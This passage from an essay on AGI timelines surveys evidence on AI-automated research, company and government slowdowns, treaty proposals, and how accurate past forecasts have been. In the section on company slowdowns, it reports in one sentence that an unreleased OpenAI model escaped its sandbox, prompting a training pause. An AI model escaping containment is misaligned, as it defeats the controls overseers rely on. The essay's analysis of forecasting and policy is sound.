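The test is severe, though. It compares the models with a single successful paper, which most human researchers trying to invent a training method with the same resources would not match either. The result does show that the models of mid-2026 could not reliably produce an advance of this size. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

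A smaller study had similar findings. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding. At Anthropic, people still choose what to try, and AI helps them try it faster. That can double the pace of progress without meeting the condition for self-sustaining research, because the work still depends on human judgment, and the supply of that grows only as fast as the company can hire. The speed-up would then level off once AI had taken over most of the routine work. It would keep growing if models also learned to choose good experiments and recognize when their own results are worthless.

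### What AI researchers expected

Researchers had identified the same obstacle a year earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

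Limits on compute came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Some of those who raised compute saw it as an engineering problem that more construction would solve, while others thought it could prevent explosive growth. One scientist at a leading AI company said that once a model can judge its own answers, human time would no longer hold back progress. Epoch AI's test suggests that the models of mid-2026 could not yet do this, or at least did not act on their judgments.

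Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. They also worked for employers who benefit from optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics face pressure against such optimism, and one doctoral student said that colleagues who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots.

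The sample cannot show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and referrals. The interviews are more useful for what the researchers said would change their minds. Several named longer software tasks, and one wondered when models would reach a 40-hour horizon. GPT-6 Astra reached it about a year later on METR's new tasks. Others named the discovery of new algorithms or a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. The tenfold gain has happened only if one accepts informal reports from Anthropic's staff. Nobody has yet seen a company that no longer needs researchers, which was the strongest sign anyone proposed.

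### Results to look for

The evidence for a speed-up should become much clearer by the end of 2027, while the evidence for a stall will take longer.

| Evidence | Would favor a speed-up | Would favor a stall | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace, measured as METR did | Three or more times the old rate | Back near the old rate | Late 2027 |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to eight hours | Nearly 90% completed unaided, including the weakest kinds | Stuck around half | End of 2027 |
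| Epoch AI's invention test, with a method the models have not seen | Matches the human gain and reports it honestly | No better than in 2026 | 2027 or 2028 |
| Largest training runs | Further gains even if computing power grows slowly | Computing power and gains slow together | 2030 to 2035 |

The second row extends OpenAI's own trend. Between March and October 2026, the odds of success rose nearly threefold on the shorter tasks and more than threefold on the longer ones. If they keep rising at the same rate for another fourteen months, both success rates will reach about 87 percent in December 2027. The average could hide a persistent weakness in one kind of work, so it would help to track each kind separately. Epoch AI has made a first list of more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Self-sustaining feedback should eventually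 raise the lowest ratings too.

If METR again found in late 2027 that progress at Anthropic was twice the old rate, that steady pace would be evidence that AI's research ability was still improving, though not that progress was exploding. Cotra reasons that discoveries get harder to find, so AI has to contribute more every month to hold that pace. A return to the old rate would suggest that the jump was temporary.

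Other companies' results would help show whether Anthropic is unusual. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini 4 Argon model has reached neither of the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. The forecasting service FutureSearch estimates about a 30 percent chance that a threshold crossing will be reported by late 2027.

Outsiders may not see all of this evidence on time. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, mainly to stay ahead of competitors and save scarce compute. Kinniment and colleagues also find the relevant abilities increasingly hard to measure, even in public models.

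A stall would be easiest to see in the early 2030s, when the cost of training runs can no longer multiply each year. A bad year before then would be weak evidence of a stall, because companies sometimes space out their largest runs, and a deliberate pause would slow progress even if the methods still worked. But if computing power, algorithms and models' performance on whole jobs all slowed together, and AI still could not choose its own experiments well, a median forecast for human-level AI in the 2060s or 2070s would be sensible by about 2035.

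## Whether companies, governments or disasters will delay it

Most of the forecasts so far assume that nothing stops the research. The HLMI dates from Grace's surveys are conditional on no "major negative disruption" to science. A war that ruined the world's chip factories or a depression that ended research funding would clearly count as one. A treaty to slow AI is harder to classify, because most of science would carry on and the treaty's supporters would not call it negative. Lifland and colleagues exclude only a substantial deliberate slowdown, so their forecast for 2027 should already allow for wars.

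### A one-in-five chance of a thirty-year halt

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI research stops at the start of 2027, stays stopped for thirty years and then resumes where it left off. If *F*(*t*) is the chance of human-level AI by year *t* without a halt, the new chance for any year after the halt is:

0.8 × *F*(*t*) + 0.2 × *F*(*t* − 30)

Grace and colleagues' 2023 curve for "every task" gives a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047, and in Adamczewski's recalculation it reaches 80 percent in 2110. During the halt, the halt scenario contributes a constant 0.2 × 10, or 2 percent, so the chance by 2047 falls from 50 percent to 0.8 × 50 + 2, or 42 percent. The new median is about 2062 with straight lines between the known points, or about 2057 with a smooth curve.

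The possibility of a halt slightly raises the probability that human-level AI will arrive between 2070 and 2075. Without a halt, that probability is about 3 percent. A halt would shift the forecast for 2040 to 2045 back 30 years to this window. The curve rises by two points a year over those six years, so the probability would be 12 percent. With a 20 percent chance of a halt, the overall probability is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12, or just under 5 percent.

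| Forecast | Median without a halt | Median with a 20% chance of one | Window without | Window with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, every task, 2023 | 2047 | 2057 to 2062 | 3% | 4–5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2057 | About 2064 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Invented short forecast: 50% by end of 2027, 90% by end of 2032 | 2027 | Mid-2029 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The LEAP row assumes that the panelists ignored the possibility of a halt. If they allowed for it, the adjustment counts the same risk twice.

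The median in the short forecast barely moves because a halt is still less likely than not. A 40 percent chance of a halt would move it only to 2032. Once the chance passes one half, the median jumps to 2057. People who expect AGI soon can therefore take the risk of a long halt seriously and still name a date within a few years.

### What the companies have done so far

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. In August it paused some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI released Astra in September, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20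 to October 1, a pause it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei considers this six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

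AI progress continues during a six-week pause in pretraining because researchers keep working. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind that figure slightly underestimates the delay. He expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

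| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year |

All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown and whose model failed to predict this year's acceleration at Anthropic. But even if every delay were ten times as long as estimated, the strictest measure would push an arrival date of 2028 back only to 2038.

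OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Since these limits concern AI that has already passed human ability, they could take full effect without delaying human-level AI.

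Many of the companies' employees think stronger measures may become necessary. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the whole field. They wrote that those tools do not exist yet, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

### Why governments might not help

Amodei first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call and the White House pushed back. But the administration has not rejected all oversight. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, though neither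 step limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

The US government restricts chips, but mainly China's access to them. Under a rule that took effect in November, companies need a license to use advanced AI chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Controls like this slow Chinese companies, which are behind, so they do little to delay the first human-level system if an American company builds it. They could delay it indirectly if a longer lead made American companies or officials more willing to slow down.

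*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A disaster might turn that opinion into law. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, and more than 70 percent considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 2026). Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI by 2035. If the short forecasts are right, though, such an accident would have to happen very soon to delay AGI.

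### A treaty designed to last a decade

One of the most detailed plans for a long slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its main scenario, "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The project thinks the deal would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in this scenario.

The two governments would first have to control the chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors would watch the few factories that can make AI chips. They would also trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centers, and move them to sites that both countries can audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

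In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that AI researchers would also have to let everyone see almost anything they can see themselves, including training code and the designs of new models. If one country disliked an experiment, it could ask the other to agree to ban it. The two countries would raise the permitted level of AI ability together.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that getting both countries to agree would be harder than checking compliance. Plan A would attract China by letting Chinese companies catch up, but that would make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Friedman's objection seems stronger than doubts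 about the monitoring equipment, because engineers can improve the equipment but can't resolve the conflict over which country leads.

A reader of the launch post also doubts that politicians will accept the idea of a race to superintelligence, and thinks that if they did, they might take over the AI companies. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and an authoritarian state might build it first. Lifland wants to pause research immediately and negotiate with China, and would resume only if China were determined to race.

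Plan A's treaty holds AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, while researchers spend several years working out how to make superintelligence safe. AI at that level can already do most white-collar jobs, so it would probably meet LEAP's definition of AGI about 35 years before the 2070 to 2075 window opens, even if the treaty worked as intended.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why the halt's designers did not aim for a much longer one. Arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might need only a little over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually allow even a university to carry out dangerous training runs.

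Better algorithms alone could undo a treaty that controlled only computing power. If algorithms improved just 1.3-fold a year, the rate Cotra assumed in 2020, then after forty years the same training run would need about 36,000 times less computation. A run that once took 100,000 chips would take about three. Supporters of stricter treaties therefore want to limit the publication of research or dismantle the chip factories. Some hope to delay human-level AI by 25 years or more, which, counting from 2030, would mean 2055 or later.

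### Reactors, clones and warheads

Opposition and high costs can hold back a technology for decades. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years. But nuclear power was already more than twenty years old, and France kept building reactors throughout the 1980s. The American slowdown limited how widely an existing technology was used, whereas a bet on AGI depends on when the first machine passes the test.

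Human cloning is a closer match because no one is known to have done it, even though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. Many countries ban the procedure, and most scientists consider it dangerous and wrong. This is good evidence that restraint can prevent a first attempt for decades, even when the remaining technical problems look solvable.

The comparison fails mainly because the incentives differ. A cloned baby would earn its creators little money and give no country an advantage over its rivals. AI already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments expect it to matter in war. The restraint on altering human embryos was also fragile. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, despite broad agreement that nobody should attempt it. An AI ban would be easier to enforce, at least for now, because the largest training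 runs need data centers that are visible from space, while a cloning laboratory fits in a few rooms.

Nuclear weapons come closer to AI's military importance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, longer than an AI treaty would need to last to reach the 2070s. It has kept the number of nuclear states small, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since then. An AI treaty with a similar record would fail someone betting on a late date, because one violator is enough to build the first AGI. Kokotajlo, in the interview with Rodriguez, points to a difference that could make an AI treaty easier to reach. A country's own AI might turn on it, which its warheads are unlikely to do, so even the leading power has a reason to hold back.

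### Wars and broken supply chains

A disaster could delay AI even if no one agreed to slow it down. The most obvious weak point is Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Suppose a war stopped production of all new AI chips for five years, while the chips already installed kept running. Algorithms have recently been improving about threefold a year, so effective compute could still grow 243-fold over those five years. At its recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would grow that much in 2.3 years, so the war would delay progress by less than three years. If the chip shortage also halved the number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency, the delay would be nearly four years.

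These estimates would be too low if the war also destroyed data centers or scattered the people who know how to make chips. Even then, a delay of several decades would require damage that industry could not repair. After 1945, West German and Japanese industry regained prewar output within about ten years. Governments at war also spend heavily on technology they think will help them win, as they did on computers and nuclear physics in the 1940s, so a war could make AGI arrive sooner.

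Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates imply about a 40 percent chance that war, a pandemic or a depression prevents transformative AGI by 2043, but that figure is little help in estimating the chance of a halt lasting thirty years.

### How long and how complete a halt would have to be

How long a halt would need to last depends on when human-level AI would otherwise arrive. The table measures progress from the end of 2026 and uses the middle of the window, 46 years later, as the target arrival date.

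| Date without a halt | Complete halt that leads to 2070–2075 | Average pace that has the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 41 to 47 years | 4% of normal |
| End of 2050 | 19 to 25 years | 52% of normal |
| End of 2057 | 12 to 18 years | 67% of normal |

On the short view, the halt would have to begin within about two years, last into the 2070s and stop almost all progress. A treaty that prevented 90 percent of progress would stretch two years of work to twenty and delay AGI only until the end of 2046. The remaining 10 percent could come from secret projects, new algorithms or permitted research. Nothing companies or governments have done so far comes close to such a treaty.

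On the mid-century view, much weaker restraint would be enough. If AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2050, halving the pace of progress from now on would delay it until the end of 2074. Heavy regulation, several wars or a long loss of investment might halve the pace without any formal halt. If a forecaster accepted the LEAP experts' curve but thought it left out halts, they would need to give a thirty-year halt only about a 36 percent chance to reach a median of 2072.

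Betting on arrival inside the window also requires knowing when the halt will end. Suppose someone who holds the short view is certain that a complete halt will begin next year, but thinks it equally likely to last any length from ten to a hundred years. That person should still give only a 6 or 7 percent chance to arrival between 2070 and 2075.

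## How accurate past forecasts have been

Many of the dates people have predicted for human-level AI have already passed. The most famous forecast came from Herbert Simon, a founder of the field who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No machine came close by his deadline, which was 1980 or 1985 depending on when he wrote the sentence. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* cites his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts, dates the sentence to 1960.

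Muehlhauser thinks people often read too much into Simon's sentence. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work that involved rough surroundings, heavy machinery or face-to-face service. That prediction has proved much more accurate than his date, but it was about which work would be cheapest to leave to people, and his claim about what machines could do still failed.

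Simon also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence around 1994, give or take ten years.

In a poll that Michie published in 1973, 27 percent of the computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, but 42 percent thought it would take more than fifty. The 42 percent were right, and theirs is one of the few fifty-year AI forecasts old enough to check.

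### Always about twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, rather than only the most famous failures. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, the date assigned a 50 percent probability if there was one, and the median if the prediction came from a group of experts. If a prediction gave a date only for AI weaker or stronger than human level, he used that date unchanged.

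Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (21) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than laypeople, and that new predictions looked just like failed ones. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

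The comparison of experts with laypeople rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, where "expert authority" seems to have meant relying on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

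| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small but clearly differ, so the original finding about laypeople doesn't hold. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

That preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who gives AGI a 1 in 30 chance of arriving each year will name a median date about twenty years away, however long they have been waiting. But keeping the yearly chance at 1 in 30 after decades of failure, without any new reason for hope, would be a mistake.

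AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives two reasons to expect published predictions of human-level AI to be too early. Optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and people are more likely to publish short dates than long ones. AI Impacts guessed that the first effect makes median dates around two decades earlier in the most optimistic groups, and that the second makes them less than a decade earlier. Correcting a median of 2045 from one of those groups for both effects would give a date between 2065 and 2075. This adjustment was reasonable in 2015, but since 2021 most forecasts of AI's abilities have underestimated the pace of progress.

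### How to score a forecast

The usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is:

(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

One question in the 2022 tournament asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' squared error is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. If AI had failed,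 the errors would have been 0.0005 and 0.007.

A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Brier scores become informative when averaged over many questions, and a bet on 2070 to 2075 is only one question. The bet would lose early if AGI arrived in 2031, for example, but it cannot win before 2070.

Even then, the result would barely distinguish two sensible forecasters. If one gave the window a 7 percent chance, the other gave it 3 percent, and AGI arrived outside it, they would score 0.0049 and 0.0009. If 7 percent was the right figure, it would take about 650 independent questions of this kind for the better forecaster's average score to lead by two standard errors, and AGI's arrival provides only one.

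### The 2022 tournament after three years

By 2025 the institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
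| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the graded questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

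Neither group's members beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat the rule. Many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favored the rule. AI was advancing quickly, though, and there too the forecasters would have been more accurate if they had expected more progress.

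The superforecasters also misjudged one of the main causes of progress. They expected spending on training to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. At 11 percent, spending would have risen by about half between 2022 and 2026, compared with about 33-fold at the 2.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for the most expensive runs. This is a serious problem for the 2077 median that their answers imply, because slow growth in spending would have been a good reason to expect AGI late.

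### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of these people were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
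| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Four of the five test results beat the forecast, but at least four would do so about one time in five even if each result were equally likely to land above or below it. The revenue miss is harder to explain. The survey gave people an outdated starting figure, but even if they had started from the correct one and predicted threefold growth, they would have forecast only $19 billion.

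In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, "AI 2027". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with its speed in the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75 percent based on new data. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, while SWE-Bench scores fell well short, at 74.5 percent in mid-2025 instead of 85. Progress on time horizons was at 66 percent of the pace on the graph the project originally published, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104 percent of the pace the model should have shown.

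Events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in about May 2029 at 65 percent of the predicted pace, or in November 2028 at 75 percent. Such small delays are impressive for a forecast that many readers found absurd. But the authors were grading their own forecast, and 2025 was the easy part to predict. The scenario's boldest claims are about AI taking over AI research in 2027.

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers had also underestimated it. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent in September. He thinks he was wrong partly because he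 assumed progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 rate.

Other groups made similar mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50 percent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that AI would reach that year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

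Some of these misses were smaller than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent almost immediately. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and earlier models had together already solved three. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds that new versions of a benchmark don't always keep the old scale, and that much of the evidence comes from a few sources. Several misses on related tests may therefore amount to one.

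Forecasts of AI's effect on work have often erred in the other direction. The small AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that had come due by September, of which only the olympiad gold medal came true. Three of the four failures were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five prominent predictions can't establish an error rate, but they are consistent with Todd's comparison. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

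### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest recorded forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, expect people to remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed.

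The researchers expected to wait about thirty years, but the wait was under two. Their date was also hard to reconcile with a forecast from a year earlier, when Grace and colleagues found a median of 2047 for machines that can do *every* task, which ought to include proving theorems. Researchers had evidently not made their dates for single abilities consistent with their date for all of them.

Better-informed forecasters were also far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 percent or less. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

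Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why some forecasts are so hard. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. They argued that if AGI needs an insight, forecasters should be much less certain of its date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with this argument, and it shows that an insight can come sooner than expected as well as later. People who expect AGI late because it depends on a missing idea should allow for someone finding that idea next year.

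In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even skeptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who now say that such results were never in doubt and choose a new test. He is right that skeptics should count this as a failed forecast. They can still deny that such results show AI can do a whole job, especially if they said before 2026 that they wouldn't.

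### How far this counts against the 2070s

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' answers imply a median of 2056, about twenty years before the superforecasters', and the experts gave two to four times as much probability to each of the four AI results. As a rough calculation, multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent. They are far from independent, because the surprisingly rapid improvement of language models led to all of them, so odds of two or four to one are more reasonable.

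Those odds favor the experts' view of the next few years of AI, but being right about those years may be a poor guide to being right about the next fifty. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the graded questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Similarly, Epoch AI's review found that people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected this to happen later. One reason is that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still think the benchmarks measure little of what human-level AI needs. Erdil's disagreement with Lifland is largely of this kind.

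The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. The forecasts were made in 2022, only eight years before that deadline but 48 years before the start of the 2070 to 2075 window.

The record of past forecasts supports a late date more strongly if the test for human-level AI is whether it can do every occupation, because forecasts that employment would change slowly have been accurate so far. But those forecasts have been tested over only a year or two, and over so short a period it is nearly always safe to forecast no large change, as it was in the early decades of electricity.

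### When medians keep moving earlier

Most groups that have forecast AGI repeatedly since 2020 now give earlier dates than they did then. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar pattern, in which people become much more worried about AI each time a better model appears. If they could have predicted that the next model would impress them, they should have been worried already.

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who gives AGI by 2050 a 40 percent chance, but is sure they will say 60 percent next year, should say 60 percent now. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters changed their minds too little each time.

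A forecast date that keeps moving later doesn't prove that the forecast was biased, because a large chance of a small delay may be balanced by a small chance of a much earlier date. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the median date for AGI is 2097 at the end of 2026 and will almost certainly move to 2099 by the end of 2027, but there is a small chance that AGI arrives during 2027 instead.

The same thing can happen in the other direction. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2050 a 50 percent chance. They think there is a 90 percent chance each year that progress continues, which would raise their forecast by two points, and a 10 percent chance that it stalls, which would lower it by 18. The expected changes cancel out, so 50 percent is the right forecast today. But there is a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) that the forecast will rise four years in a row. An observer might then call this person slow to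 learn, even though the forecast rose only because the unlikely stall did not happen.

This excuse works better for AGI dates than for benchmark scores. A stall in the early 2030s, when spending on training runs reaches its limits, is the kind of rare event that could move the dates sharply later again. The excuse doesn't work for the forecasters who thought a score above 20 percent on MATH extremely unlikely, because the result was far outside the range they had allowed for. Similar groups kept missing in the same direction for years afterward, although each result should have corrected the next forecast. Some of the misses were related, because many groups changed their forecasts together after ChatGPT appeared.

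Bettors shouldn't assume that forecasts will keep moving in the same direction. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five, but over the year to February 2026 the predicted date moved two years later. Anyone who had expected the decline to continue would have changed their date in the wrong direction.

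## How bets on AGI dates compare with structured forecasting

Metaculus users can revise a forecast as often as they like, but people who sign a bet cannot change its date, odds or definition unless both agree, and the loser has to pay. Supporters of betting think the prospect of paying makes people more careful about what they claim. People have bet on AI for more than twenty years, though usually on a test or a disaster rather than AGI itself.

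### The best-known wagers

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) was the first wager on Long Bets, a site the Long Now Foundation runs to encourage long-term thinking. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil does.

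Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules of the bet in *A wager on the Turing test*. In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

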